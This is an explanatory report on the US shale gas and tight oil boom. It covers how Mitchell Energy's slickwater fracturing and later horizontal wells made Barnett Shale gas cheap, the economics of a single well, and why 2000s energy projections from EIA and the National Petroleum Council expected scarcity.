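# The US shale gas and tight oil boom and the projections that missed it

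## What shale gas and tight oil are, and how energy projections are made

The shale boom is the rise in US natural gas and crude oil output that began in the second half of the 2000s, after drilling companies learned to extract both fuels cheaply from rock that had been too dense to drill profitably. It more than doubled US output of each fuel and turned the country from a very large energy importer into a net exporter. Government and industry analysts had expected gas output to grow slowly, oil output to decline, and imports of both to rise.

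### Output, trade and prices since 2005

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency inside the US Department of Energy, keeps the official US energy statistics and publishes the best-known projections. EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2005* puts US gas output for that year at 18.2 trillion cubic feet (Tcf) and consumption at 22.0 Tcf. The country imported 4.3 Tcf and exported 0.8 Tcf, so net imports covered about a sixth of consumption. Companies were planning terminals to import more gas as liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it.

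The November 10 edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts average US natural gas output in 2026 at 113.0 billion cubic feet a day (Bcf/d), or about 41 Tcf for the year (1 Bcf/d equals 0.365 Tcf a year). LNG exports alone, at 17.6 Bcf/d or 6.4 Tcf, exceed the country's total gas imports in 2005.

| | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry gas production, Bcf/d | 50 | 59 | 74 | 92 | 108 | 113 |
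| Crude oil production, mb/d | 5.2 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| Net gas imports, Bcf/d | 10 | 7 | 3 | −7 | −16 | −19 |
| Net petroleum imports, mb/d | 12.5 | 9.4 | 4.7 | −0.6 | −2.8 | −4.2 |
| Henry Hub gas price, $ per million Btu | 8.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

In the table, mb/d means million barrels a day, and a negative import figure means net exports. Henry Hub is a pipeline junction in Louisiana whose gas price is the US benchmark. A thousand cubic feet of gas contains roughly a million British thermal units (Btu) of heat. The gas quantities for 2005 and 2010 are daily rates calculated from the annual totals in the 2005 review and in EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2010*. For 2025 and 2026, gas output and price come from the November outlook, crude output from the October edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), and both trade rows from the August edition. The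 other figures are rounded annual averages from EIA's historical series. Prices are not adjusted for inflation.

All gas output figures in the table are for dry gas. Press reports often quote marketed gas instead, which is a larger number because it still includes ethane, propane and other liquids that processing plants later remove. EIA put marketed output in 2025 at about 118 Bcf/d and dry output at 107.6 Bcf/d. Comparing the marketed figure for 2025 with the dry figure for 2005 overstates the growth by nearly 11 Bcf/d, about a fifth of US gas production in 2005.

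Gas output rose while the price fell, so the cost of supply must have dropped. If producers had only been responding to high prices by drilling costlier rock, they would not have kept supplying the extra gas at $2 and $3. The 2005 and 2020 prices are both somewhat extreme, because hurricanes shut down production in the Gulf of Mexico in 2005 and the pandemic affected prices in 2020. But the average price for 2010, as EIA noted soon afterwards, was already well below that of any year from 2003 to 2008. US prices have since diverged from prices abroad. In October 2026, with war in the Persian Gulf holding up LNG shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, European gas futures averaged $28.51 per million Btu, while EIA expects Henry Hub to average $3.37 for the year.

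The oil boom came later. Crude output barely changed between 2005 and 2010, then rose by about 70% in five years. In the trade row, "petroleum" includes much more than crude. In 2025 the United States still imported 2.2 mb/d more crude than it exported, according to EIA's August tables, and the petroleum surplus came from refined products and other liquids. Net exports of ethane, propane and similar light liquids were 2.9 mb/d, slightly more than the whole petroleum surplus of 2.8 mb/d. Gas processing plants produced over 90% of the country's supply of those liquids, so a good part of the apparent oil surplus is a by-product of gas. The 2026 figure is also partly due to the war, because the government has been releasing crude from its emergency reserve.

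### The rock and the wells

Permeability is the ease with which a fluid moves through rock. It differs from porosity, the share of the rock that is empty space: a rock can hold plenty of gas in its pores and still release almost none, if the pores barely connect. Engineers measure permeability in darcies, after Henry Darcy, the French engineer whose law of 1856 gives the flow of a liquid through a porous material as

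q = k · A · Δp / (μ · L)

where q is the volume that flows per second, k the permeability, A the area the fluid flows through, Δp the pressure difference that drives it, μ the fluid's viscosity and L the distance it has to travel. Gas needs a correction because it expands as pressure falls, but the roles of k, A and L stay the same. A good sandstone might have a permeability of 100 millidarcies. For shale 0.0001 millidarcies is ordinary, a million times less.

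Oil and gas form in fine-grained rock, usually shale, that is rich in the remains of dead organisms. Over millions of years, some of the oil and gas seeps out and rises until a layer of impermeable rock stops it, and it collects in the pores of sandstone or limestone to form a conventional reservoir. A vertical well into such a reservoir can flow for years under the reservoir's own pressure, so the hard part is finding it. In a tight reservoir, much of the oil and gas never left the source rock, or went no further than a dense layer next to it. Tight reservoirs are easy to find, since they can extend under whole counties and geologists may have known of them for decades, but for most of the twentieth century their oil and gas were hard to extract at a profit.

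Companies can do little to raise the permeability k across a whole formation, so they use hydraulic fracturing to change A and L instead. A crew pumps water, sand and small amounts of chemicals down the well at a pressure high enough to crack the rock. When the pumps stop, the sand stays behind and holds the cracks open. The cracks shorten the distance L that gas must travel through the rock and greatly increase the area A through which it can escape. Output from a fractured shale well typically falls by more than half in its first year, as the rock nearest the cracks drains, so a company has to keep drilling to maintain its production.

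Horizontal drilling multiplies the effect of fracturing. In a shale layer 100 metres thick, a vertical well touches 100 metres of shale, whereas a well that turns sideways and runs through the layer for three kilometres touches thirty times as much, and the crew can fracture it section by section. Neither method was new in 2005. By then Mitchell Energy, a Texas gas company, had found a cheap way to fracture shale, and other firms were combining it with horizontal wells. The combination kept improving, and EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) attributes the gains from about 2008 onward to longer horizontal sections, better fracturing and higher recovery rates.

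Shale gas is the natural gas that such wells produce from shale. Tight oil is the crude oil they produce from shale and other rocks of similarly low permeability. In the Bakken formation of North Dakota, for instance, much of the oil comes from a layer of siltstone and dolomite between two shales, which is one reason to prefer "tight oil" to "shale oil". The largest source today is the Permian region of Texas and New Mexico. EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) forecasts 6.8 mb/d for the region, about half the national total.

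Oil shale, despite the name, is a different material. It contains kerogen, a solid that has not yet turned into oil and will not flow even if the rock is fractured. A producer must heat the rock to several hundred degrees, either in a plant after mining it or in place underground. The largest American deposits are in Colorado, Utah and Wyoming. The distinction matters when reading old projections, because the "unconventional" US oil from shale in models of the 2000s was oil made from kerogen.

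Estimates of how much oil or gas a formation holds also depend on what one counts. The technically recoverable resource is the amount that current technology could extract, regardless of cost. How much companies drill also depends on price. In a March 2026 Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas survey cited by EIA, oil executives put the average break-even price, at which a new well covers its costs, at $69 a barrel in the Permian's Midland Basin and $63 in its Delaware Basin. US crude had averaged $65 in 2025, close to these break-even prices, and with war it rose to $84 over the first eight months of 2026. A technical advance can both raise the technically recoverable resource and lower the break-even price, in which case output may grow much faster than either change alone would suggest.

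### Outlooks, cases and envelopes

An energy outlook is a set of long-range projections from one model, run several times under different assumptions. The most important one for this report is EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook* (AEO), which federal law requires the agency to produce. Each edition is labeled by year, as in AEO2006, and consists mostly of tables with a row for each quantity and a column for each year. The gas table in EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2006 with Projections to 2030* (2005) shows dry gas production rising slowly from 18.1 Tcf in 2005 to 19.1 Tcf in 2012.

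EIA's projections come from the National Energy Modeling System (NEMS). It has separate modules for each fuel's supply, for conversion sectors such as power generation, and for homes, businesses, industry and transport. The modules exchange prices and quantities. If gas gets cheaper, for example, the power module projects that power plants will burn more of it, and the added demand feeds back into the price. Some of the most important inputs come from outside NEMS, including oil price paths and projections of economic growth that others have developed. EIA also runs a commercial macroeconomic model alongside NEMS and passes results between the two until they converge.

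The reference case is the central run of a model, and it normally assumes that current laws stay in place and that technology and behaviour keep changing roughly as they have. A side case reruns the same model with one or a few assumptions changed. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) has ten side cases. In the High Oil and Gas Supply case, each shale or tight well eventually yields 50% more than in the reference case, undiscovered resources offshore and in Alaska are 50% larger, and technology improves 50% faster. The Low Oil and Gas Supply case cuts the same quantities by 50%. Other cases change economic growth, the cost of zero-carbon power, electricity demand from data centers, or regulation.

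The envelope is the span between the lowest and highest values that any case in one outlook gives for a particular year. In AEO2026, the envelope for 2050 is 6.4 to 18.7 mb/d for US crude output and 82 to 174 Bcf/d for dry gas. The two supply cases set all four limits. Most of the other runs put crude between 12.4 and 12.7 mb/d, so the growth and policy cases alone would suggest little uncertainty. The width of an envelope reflects only the assumptions that modelers chose to vary, and it has no probability attached. The 50% used in the supply cases is a round number, applied in both directions, and EIA doesn't estimate how likely such a change is. Practical limits also affect the choice of cases. For economic growth, EIA had only the three scenarios developed by its outside supplier, S&P Global.

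A forecast is a statement of what will happen, while a projection is a statement of what would happen if certain assumptions held. Forecasts also rest on assumptions, but forecasters choose the ones that seem likely, stand behind the result, and revise it as news arrives. EIA produces both. Its monthly *Short-Term Energy Outlook* is a forecast that covers the next one to two years. The forecast Henry Hub price for 2027 was $3.31 in the August 2026 edition, $3.16 in October's and $2.88 in November's. The AEO is a projection, and EIA now says so more bluntly. In 2026 it renamed the reference case the "Counterfactual Baseline" and told readers not to regard it as the most likely case.

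The distinction is useful. Tax credits for wind and solar power had expiry dates, so past reference cases assumed they would expire, but Congress kept extending them and renewable output beat the projections. EIA could fairly reply that it had described a world without the extensions. That defence is weaker for shale, because EIA attributes much of the gap between projected and actual gas output to productivity gains larger than the model had assumed, and supply models are meant to estimate how much gas a well will yield and at what cost. People also use the outlook to make decisions. A company deciding in 2005 whether to build an LNG import terminal needed an estimate of future US gas output, and a conditional projection helped only as far as its conditions were plausible.

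### Coverage

One way to judge a range after the fact is its coverage: the share of realized values that fell inside it. Suppose an invented outlook from 2005 gave these envelopes for a country's gas output, in Tcf:

- 2010: envelope 20 to 24, actual output 23, inside.
- 2015: envelope 21 to 26, actual output 29, outside.
- 2020: envelope 22 to 28, actual output 34, outside.

Coverage is one in three, or 33%. Whether that is bad depends on what the range was meant to cover. EIA publishes 95% confidence intervals for the Henry Hub price alongside its short-term forecasts, and about 95 in 100 outcomes should fall inside such intervals. An envelope has no such target, but a planner who treats it as the range of outcomes to prepare for will want most of them to fall within it. In some years, actual US gas output exceeded even the High Oil and Gas Supply case.

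Interpreting coverage also requires knowing how wide the range is and how far the misses depend on each other. A range from zero to a thousand would cover everything but be useless to a planner. In the invented example, output rose above the range by 2015 and stayed there, so the misses in 2015 and 2020 are closer to one mistake than to two. Counting every year in between would add more misses without adding much evidence.

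## How drillers learned to produce gas from shale, 1976 to 2005

The technique that made shale gas cheap took about 25 years to develop, mainly at one company, Mitchell Energy, and in one Texas field. Engineers knew nearly all of its components well before anyone made much money by combining them. The most thorough history is *A Retrospective Review of Shale Gas Development in the United States* (Wang and Krupnick, 2013), by two economists at Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute. It relies heavily on a 2007 book by Dan Steward, a geologist and former Mitchell executive, so a good part of the record is an insider's account.

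### Federal research and a tax credit

In the 1970s federal price ceilings gave producers little reason to look for gas, and by 1975 suppliers were withholding promised deliveries equal to 30% of interstate demand. In 1976 federal agencies started the Eastern Gas Shales Program to study rock that the industry had mostly ignored, the shales from the Devonian period in the Appalachian, Michigan and Illinois basins. Small firms had been getting a little gas from these shales since the 1920s. The Department of Energy (DOE) spent $137 million (in 1999 dollars) on the program between 1978 and 1992, about two-thirds of it in the first five years.

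Much of the work consisted of field trials whose cost DOE shared with companies. More than 50 trials tested foam as a fracturing fluid. Foam needed 75 to 90% less water than older treatments, and by 1979 it was the preferred method in Appalachian shale. In 1986 DOE and its partners drilled a horizontal well in Wayne County, West Virginia, and fractured seven intervals along it. The design was close to that of a modern shale well, but it had little commercial effect. US shale gas output rose from 0.07 Tcf in 1978 to 0.2 Tcf in 1992, about 1% of national production.

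In 1980 Congress added a subsidy, the Section 29 tax credit. It paid producers of Devonian shale gas 52 cents per thousand cubic feet at first and 94 cents by 1992, when gas at the wellhead usually sold for $1.50 to $2.50. Wells begun by the end of 1992 could earn the credit until 2002. MPR News' *Decades of federal dollars helped fuel gas boom* (2012) puts the cost at $10 billion. The Barnett Shale, which lies under the Fort Worth area of Texas, formed after the Devonian period, so Mitchell had to claim the credit for its gas there as "tight gas", a category that earned a flat 52 cents and was ineligible for several years.

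In the 1980s, there was a great deal to read about shale in Appalachia but almost nothing about the Barnett. The large national studies of unconventional gas in 1978 and 1980 omitted it. The National Petroleum Council, an industry body that advises the government, left it out again in 1992, citing "limited knowledge".

### Mitchell Energy and the expensive fracture

Mitchell Energy, the largest gas producer in North Texas, owned a large processing plant there and had a long-term contract to supply a pipeline serving Chicago. The shallow fields that fed both would run down in about a decade. According to *George P. Mitchell and the Barnett Shale* (2013), a history in the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT, the company's founder gave his staff ten years to replace the revenue. The contract paid about $1.25 per Mcf more than the spot price, which gave the company money to experiment.

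In 1981 Mitchell drilled the C.W. Slay No. 1 well down through the Barnett and fractured the shale lightly. The well yielded about 250 Mcf a day, too little for the pipeline company to pay for a connection. Through 1986 Mitchell deepened 41 wells into the shale. This was a fairly cheap way to explore, because Mitchell chose wells where it expected the shallower gas to cover the whole cost.

Its engineers began with foam because it worked in Appalachia, but soon replaced it with gel, which is water thickened so that it can carry more sand. By 1986 they had settled on a "massive" fracture designed to reach 1,500 feet into the rock on each side of the well, using about a million pounds of sand and 13,000 barrels of gel. Wells treated this way started at 900 to 1,200 Mcf a day, around four times the Slay well's rate. Company engineers estimated in 1989 that each would yield about 1 billion cubic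 feet (Bcf) over 25 years, just enough to meet the company's investment criteria. The whole well cost $750,000 to $950,000, including $350,000 to $450,000 for the fracture.

Between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, Mitchell made many small improvements. It cut drilling time from around 20 days to 11 and drilling cost by about 15%. From 1994 its engineers stopped using nitrogen and an acid treatment in fracturing and switched to cheaper sand in some areas, which saved another 10% on fracturing with no loss of output. Recovery per well improved more than costs did. Kuuskraa, Koperna and colleagues (1998), in *Barnett shale rising star in Fort Worth basin*, estimated that typical wells from the 1980s would yield 0.4 to 0.5 Bcf each, compared with 0.8 to 0.9 Bcf for those from 1991 to 1996.

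Even so, by 1997 Mitchell had put about a quarter of a billion dollars into the Barnett and had not earned it back. Its gas price had dropped by about a dollar per Mcf in 1995, when the pipeline company bought out the contract, and a new Barnett well then did little better than break even.

Outsiders learned about this slowly, partly because Mitchell wanted it that way. In 1987 his engineers proposed bringing in the Gas Research Institute (GRI), which ran research for the gas industry, funded by a pipeline surcharge. Mitchell put them off for about three years while he leased land, because publicity would have raised lease prices. Once GRI was involved, results began appearing in the trade press. *Research findings help characterize Fort Worth basin's Barnett shale* (Lancaster, McKetta and Lowry, 1993) described the geology, the fracture treatments and the production data.

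The 1998 article by Kuuskraa and colleagues, two of whom worked at the US Geological Survey, was the best public account before the breakthrough. It reported that the Barnett field produced 0.08 Bcf/d from over 300 wells and that drilling had sped up after the tax credit closed to new wells. It also showed how quickly estimates of recoverable gas were growing: 1.4 Tcf on the evidence available in 1990, 3.4 Tcf in a 1996 government assessment, and 10 Tcf if companies drilled the best areas more densely. But the article made an important error in describing the main economic risk as finding places where the shale was already naturally fractured. Mitchell's team had concluded as early as 1986 that natural fractures contributed nothing to Barnett output. The article also reported that well performance had slipped a little since 1992 and left open whether the best sites were used up.

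### Slickwater

By then Mitchell was testing a replacement for gel. In 1996 its engineers had fractured one well with far too little gel to carry the sand properly, and the well turned out to be excellent. The following year they met engineers from a Union Pacific railroad affiliate that was fracturing a tight sandstone in East Texas with large volumes of almost plain water and very little sand. This method is known as slickwater or light-sand fracturing. Crews had already fractured wells with water in the 1950s, before gels became standard.

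Fracturing with thin water and little sand contradicted most engineers' belief that a good fracture needed as much sand as the company could afford. Bowker (2007), in *Development of the Barnett Shale Play, Fort Worth Basin*, explains why that belief was wrong for the Barnett. The shale is so impermeable that a crack with hardly any sand in it still carries gas far more easily than the surrounding rock. Production is limited by the flow from the rock into the crack, so money is better spent on increasing the fracture area (A in Darcy's law) than on propping the cracks open with more sand. Thin water also enters small fissures that gel cannot, and it leaves no residue to block them.

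Mitchell's first three slickwater wells were only marginal successes, but by October 1998 the company had found that the new treatment gave similar initial output to gel fracturing and better output later. Sources disagree on the savings. Steward, in a history of the field for Hart Energy, says the fracture cost about half as much, while Bowker, who worked on the Barnett at Mitchell, says 70% less. The earliest and lowest estimate is in Fletcher (2000), *Mitchell succeeds with light sand fracing in Barnett shale*, where Mitchell's manager for North Texas put the saving at 20% of the cost of the whole well. On an $850,000 well that is $170,000, or a bit over 40% of the cost of a typical gel fracture.

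The cheap fracture became more valuable when Mitchell learned that the shale held about three times as much gas as it and GRI had measured in 1991. The error came to light when Chevron sampled its own well in 1997 and Mitchell hired a geologist who knew the data. Mitchell was recovering less than 10% of the gas, but the old figure suggested it was recovering 30%, which is very good for such rock and left no reason to go back for more.

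The company began fracturing the upper layer of the Barnett as well as the lower, which added about 0.25 Bcf per well. It also began refracturing old wells, which added about 0.5 Bcf on average. The Slay well, which Mitchell had shut down as uneconomic in 1998, returned to production at over 1,100 Mcf a day.

Other companies could read about the method in *Oil & Gas Journal* by September 1999. Fletcher's article in the same journal the next July reported the cost saving, the extra gas per well and a doubling of Mitchell's Barnett output to 0.17 Bcf/d in just over a year. It also quoted the manager's view that the program was lucrative even at $2 per Mcf. Mitchell Energy (2001) told investors in a share prospectus that it planned 276 Barnett wells that year and expected its gas production to grow by 20% a year for three years. By mid-2001 the Barnett was the fourth largest gas-producing field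 in Texas, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Mitchell Energy increases proven reserves 38% this year*. Mitchell's 0.2 Bcf/d was still less than half a percent of US output.

### The economics of one well

Working through one well shows why Fletcher's two figures, a 20% lower cost and a third more gas, mattered so much to the start of the boom.

Take a gel-fractured Barnett well of about 1997 that cost $850,000, the middle of Wang and Krupnick's range. Mitchell said that an extra 0.25 Bcf amounted to 33% more gas, so the older wells must have been yielding about 0.75 Bcf. The timing of that gas matters too. Engineers describe a shale well's falling output with a hyperbolic decline curve, whose simplest form is

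q(t) = q₀ / (1 + D · t)

where q(t) is the rate of output after t years, q₀ the initial rate and D the initial rate of decline. Adding up the output to year t gives

Q(t) = (q₀ / D) · ln(1 + D · t)

Kuuskraa and colleagues describe a well that produced 0.33 Bcf in its first three years, out of an expected total of 0.83 Bcf. If that total covers 25 years, D is about 0.77. A well with the same curve and a total of 0.75 Bcf starts at about 526 Mcf a day, loses 44% of that rate within a year, and produces 142 million cubic feet in its first year. Real wells produced a similar amount. Among 173 Barnett wells drilled up to 1994, the median output in a well's best year was 135 million cubic feet.

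Let the break-even price include a return of 10% a year on the cost of the well. Discounting at 10% reduces the value of later gas, so that 25 years of output R is worth about as much as 0.60 R sold on the first day. Suppose also that the company keeps 70% of the price after the landowner's royalty, taxes and running costs. The break-even price P for a well that costs C is then

P = C / (0.70 × 0.60 × R)

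| | Cost of well | Output in first year, million cubic feet | Output in 25 years, Bcf | Break-even price per Mcf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gel fracture | $850,000 | 142 | 0.75 | $2.70 |
| Lower cost only | $680,000 | 142 | 0.75 | $2.16 |
| More gas only | $850,000 | 190 | 1.00 | $2.02 |
| Slickwater (both) | $680,000 | 190 | 1.00 | $1.62 |

According to its prospectus, Mitchell received an average gas price of $2.62 in 1997, $2.15 in 1998 and $2.42 in 1999. At all three prices the gel well loses a little money and the slickwater well makes money, which fits both the complaint that wells were only breaking even and the manager's remark about $2 gas. The 70% is a guess, and the sale of liquids would lower every figure in the last column, but neither affects the comparison much. Slickwater cuts cost to 0.8 of its old value and raises output to 1.33 times, so the break-even price falls to 0.6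 of its old value, a drop of 40%. That figure is somewhat too large if Mitchell's 20% saving left out the cost of fracturing the upper layer.

Slickwater had a larger effect on the field as a whole than on a single well, because sites differ in how much gas they yield. Kuuskraa and colleagues expected 80% of new Barnett wells to recover more than 0.3 Bcf, half to recover more than 0.6 and 20% to recover more than 1.2, which fits a lognormal distribution. At the 1998 price of $2.15, a gel-fractured well had to recover 0.94 Bcf to break even, and about 29% of sites would have yielded that much. With slickwater, a site is worth drilling if gel would have recovered 0.56 Bcf from it, which is true of about 53% of sites. Slickwater therefore nearly doubles the number of sites worth drilling, and it recovers a third more gas from each than gel would.

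These well economics depend on the long tail of the decline curve, which nobody had yet observed for a full 25 years. World Oil's *What's new in exploration* described the flattening of the decline after two or three years as the economic premise of the whole Barnett development. A sceptical analysis in World Oil (2007) stopped counting a well's gas once output fell to 76 Mcf a day. On the curve above, the gel well reaches that level in under eight years, with about a third of its expected gas still in the ground. Excluding that gas raises the break-even price by only about a fifth, because gas sold so late has little present value. An error of that size would have made the gel well unprofitable, but not the slickwater well.

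Costs continued to fall and output to rise. Givens, Zhao and Steward report in *The Barnett Shale* that by the mid-2000s a vertical well in the heart of the field cost about $600,000 and recovered 1.25 Bcf. The same formula gives a break-even price of $1.14, at a time when gas sold for more than $5.

### Horizontal wells and multi-stage fracturing

Geology limited where slickwater fracturing worked. In the core of the field, hard limestone below the Barnett stops the cracks from spreading downward. But most of the shale lies further west and south, where the limestone is missing or weak, and fractures from vertical wells there tended to break through into a layer full of salt water.

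Mitchell tried horizontal wells four times. The first, in 1991 with help from GRI, was unsuccessful. Two more in 1998, drilled where the limestone was missing, worked mechanically, and the fractures stayed inside the shale, but the wells produced too little gas to pay for themselves. The company abandoned a fourth in 2000 after spending over half a million dollars. Steward writes that the engineers thought the 1998 wells had done poorly because they had pumped only as much fluid as they would for a vertical well. But Mitchell put itself up for sale in late 1999, and further horizontal drilling had to wait.

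Devon Energy, a larger independent producer, bought Mitchell for $3.5 billion in January 2002 and applied for its first horizontal well permits within four months. Two of the new wells were in areas where Mitchell had failed, and Devon gave them fractures two and a half to three times the size of a vertical well's. They started at 2.5 and 3.3 times the average rate of Mitchell's recent vertical wells. Three others, in safer areas, started at more than 3.5 times that rate. Only initial rates were available at first, but if total recovery rose in proportion, a company could pay three times as much for a horizontal well, about $2 million in the example above, and have the same break-even price.

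Crews fracture a long horizontal well in stages, because fluid pumped into the whole length at once escapes through the weakest spots. DOE had applied this principle in its West Virginia well in 1986. Devon and a smaller company, Republic Energy, used a service in the Barnett from the contractor Halliburton that placed many fractures one at a time along the well.

Texas requires companies to report production, so Devon's results became public in July 2003. That year 25 other operators applied for more than 100 permits to drill horizontal wells across seven counties. A horizontal well can run into a fault or out of the shale. Devon knew from Mitchell's experience that three-dimensional seismic surveys helped to avoid this, but it kept the knowledge to itself. Republic found the same thing late in 2003 and shared it, after which most operators insisted on a survey before drilling. Some also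 drilled separate wells to detect the tiny tremors from a fracture and map how far it had spread.

The productive area grew fast. In 2003 Bowker knew of no economic wells in places without the limestone barriers, including western Johnson County and part of Parker County. In 2005 the head of EOG Resources, which had half a million acres outside the old core, told Petroleum News that Johnson County was "in the bag" and that he felt the same about Parker. That year companies brought more horizontal than vertical wells into production in the Barnett for the first time. No major oil company was active there in 2003, when the field had 44 operators and produced more than 0.56 Bcf/d, about 1% of US output.

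### The dispute over credit

The Breakthrough Institute, a California think tank, has made the best-known case that the boom was a government achievement. *Where the Shale Gas Revolution Came From* (Trembath, Jenkins and colleagues, 2012) argues that federal programs were essential at every stage, from diamond-studded drill bits to the tax credit. It quotes Steward himself: "You cannot diminish DOE's involvement." Physics Today's *What was the federal role in starting the shale gas revolution* quotes a writer with an opposing view, who called the use of these technologies in shale "largely a product of American entrepreneurship".

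Several of the Institute's specific claims fit poorly with the history of the Barnett. MasterResource, a free-market blog that set out to rebut them, quotes the claim that Mitchell adapted slickwater from the massive fracturing that DOE had demonstrated in 1977. But slickwater replaced massive fracturing, and Mitchell got the idea for it from another company. Trembath and colleagues also say that GRI's maps of underground fractures were particularly useful to Mitchell throughout the 1990s, whereas Wang and Krupnick report that Mitchell's mapping tests in 1995 and 1997 both failed. Mapping worked there only around 2000, after the breakthrough. The tax credit closed to new wells at about the time Mitchell more than doubled its yearly Barnett drilling. GRI's faulty measurement of the gas in the shale probably delayed the company by several years.

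The federal government seems to have contributed more at the beginning and end of this period than in the middle. The Appalachian program was the reason to think shale might be worth testing, and it supplied the first methods Mitchell tried. DOE also helped pay for a record-sized fracture in another of Mitchell's Texas fields, where Mitchell's engineers learned the technique they later took to the Barnett. Fracture mapping, which grew out of work at national laboratories, became important once companies were drilling horizontally near water-filled rock. The National Research Council reviewed DOE's work in 2001 and called its role "influential" in fracturing tight gas rock and "absent or minimal" in horizontal drilling and seismic imaging, which the oil industry had developed for its own purposes.

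Trembath and colleagues also argue that other countries have shale and active oil companies, but the country that succeeded was the one that paid for decades of public research. But the United States differed from those countries in many other ways. Wang and Krupnick list private ownership of mineral rights, a dense pipeline network open to any producer, and many independent gas companies that were big enough to experiment but lacked the better prospects that occupied the majors. They consider technical innovation the most important cause and decline to put numbers on the rest, since nobody can observe what would have happened in the United States without them.

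A company can rarely patent a way of fracturing rock, and competitors soon copy it. This might have stopped George Mitchell if he had not been able to profit from mineral rights. A company can lease land cheaply while the gas underneath seems worthless, then sell once the method works, which is roughly how Mitchell was eventually paid for his seventeen years of losses.

Mitchell received $4.23 per Mcf in 2000, and at that price even the old gel-fractured well in the worked example is comfortably profitable. Higher prices would therefore have brought more shale drilling even without slickwater, and they certainly sped up the rush after 2003, but they cannot explain why some wells were profitable at $2.

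## What forecasters expected between 2000 and 2006

In 2005, the year new horizontal wells first outnumbered vertical ones in the Barnett, Congress ordered the Department of Energy to prepare a "Natural Gas Shortage Report". Government agencies, gas producers, large gas users and economists argued about how high prices would go and what to do about them, but almost all expected the United States to run short of cheap domestic gas and to cover the gap with LNG and gas piped from the Arctic. They also expected oil output to fall and oil imports to grow.

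### Why scarcity looked likely

This opinion was fairly new for gas. *Comments on Analysis Needed For Evaluating U.S. Natural Gas Policies* (Costello, Huntington and Wilson, 2006) traced how fast it formed. As late as 1999, the National Petroleum Council, the industry's advisory body, concluded that there was enough gas to meet growing demand "well into the twenty-first century". Until 2003, EIA kept projecting a 2015 gas price of about $3 per million Btu, in 2002 dollars.

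When gas prices spiked in 2000, producers doubled the number of rigs drilling for gas, but output in the lower 48 states (all except Alaska and Hawaii) rose by less than 5%. It fell again soon after the rigs stopped work.

The National Petroleum Council's *Balancing Natural Gas Policy* (2003) made the fullest case for scarcity, drawing on this episode and ten years of production records. New wells initially produced about as much gas as earlier ones, but their output fell faster and they yielded less in total. Without new drilling, US output would shrink by 25 to 30% a year. The Council calculated that 80% of the gas produced ten years later would have to come from wells not yet drilled, and it doubted that producers could do more than hold output steady even if prices stayed high.

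The evidence was good for the wells it covered, but the Council's chart of falling recovery per well leaves out the deepwater Gulf of Mexico and all "nonconventional" gas, its term for gas from tight rock, shale and coal seams. In the Barnett Shale, recovery per well had been rising since the 1980s. Including it would barely have changed a national average because the field was still small. An analyst would have had to look at the field separately to notice that its wells were getting better while most others got worse.

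### The Council's two scenarios

More than 300 people worked on the Council's study over twelve months. The chief executive of Burlington Resources, a gas producer, chaired the committee, and the head of Exxon Mobil led the work on supply. The group modeled two scenarios to 2025.

In Reactive Path, governments keep encouraging gas use while restricting where companies may drill. In Balanced Future, they open more federal land and coastal waters to drilling, issue permits faster and make it easier for factories and power plants to switch fuels. The Council considered both scenarios more favourable than business as usual, because they required a large new import industry and a pipeline from Alaska.

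US gas output rises from 18.5 Tcf in 2002 to 20.9 Tcf in 2025 in the Reactive Path scenario and 20.8 Tcf in Balanced Future. About two-thirds of the increase comes from Alaska, where a $20 billion pipeline from the North Slope opens in 2013 or 2014 and carries 4 Bcf/d. Reactive Path includes seven new LNG import terminals in North America and Balanced Future includes nine. The LNG supply chain costs $90 billion to $115 billion in total. The Council expected almost all growth in onshore lower-48 output to come from the Rocky Mountains, far from the Barnett Shale in Texas.

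The scenarios assumed that technology would keep improving gradually, and the Council attributed 14% of projected output in 2025 to these improvements. Neither scenario considered "ground-breaking new technology that could fundamentally alter demand patterns or supply potential" or a failure to build the Arctic pipelines. The Council listed both among several possibilities it thought too unlikely to include in a base scenario, though it tested the loss of the Alaska pipeline separately and found that gas prices would be about 8% higher from 2015 to 2025. The Alaska pipeline was never built, and new technology did transform supply.

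The industry assumed less gas was left than the government did. According to EIA's *Natural Gas Markets*, which compares the Council's scenarios with AEO2004, EIA assumed 1,065 Tcf of unproved gas in the lower 48, while the Council assumed 770 Tcf in Reactive Path and 874 Tcf in Balanced Future. The gap was proportionally larger for unconventional gas, for which EIA assumed 475 Tcf and the Council assumed 216 Tcf and 234 Tcf in the same two scenarios.

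This pessimism suited companies that wanted more land opened to drilling, and some early readers of the critique by Costello and colleagues suspected the study of bias for that reason. But self-interest can't explain much of the expected scarcity, because EIA had no drilling rights to gain and projected a similar mix of flat output and rising imports. Public debate was mostly about remedies. Oil & Gas Journal's *New NPC natural gas report receives praise, criticism* reported that producers welcomed the study, while consumer and environmental groups wanted more emphasis on efficiency and conservation.

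### The critique of the Council's study

Costello, Huntington and Wilson published their main criticism in *The Energy Journal* in 2005 and sent it to the Department of Energy the following January. They accepted that the old fields were in decline, but objected that in the Council's model neither producers nor consumers reacted much to high prices, so prices stayed high for decades unless the government stepped in.

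Costello and colleagues checked this by comparing model runs that differed in only one respect. If two runs have the same gas in the ground but different demand, the run with stronger demand has higher prices, and companies should develop their gas sooner. To measure how much sooner, the researchers took the difference in cumulative output by 2020 and divided it by daily output that year, which gives a number of days. In the Council's model, a price difference averaging more than $0.50 per million Btu over ten years brought production forward by 14 days in Texas and its neighbours and by 23 days in the Rocky Mountain region. In several other models, which Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum had compared in 2003, similar price differences brought production forward by 50 to a few hundred days.

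The demand side was just as rigid. Power companies built the same mix of plants in the Council's abundant-gas case, where the price averaged $4.44, as in its scarce-gas case, where it averaged $8.55. The Council set LNG quantities by hand, and it put more LNG into the scenario with lower prices because it assumed permits there would take one year less. US regulators had counted about 45 Bcf/d of existing, planned and proposed import capacity for North America. The Reactive Path scenario had only 12.5 Bcf/d in place after twenty years of prices that should have made new terminals very profitable.

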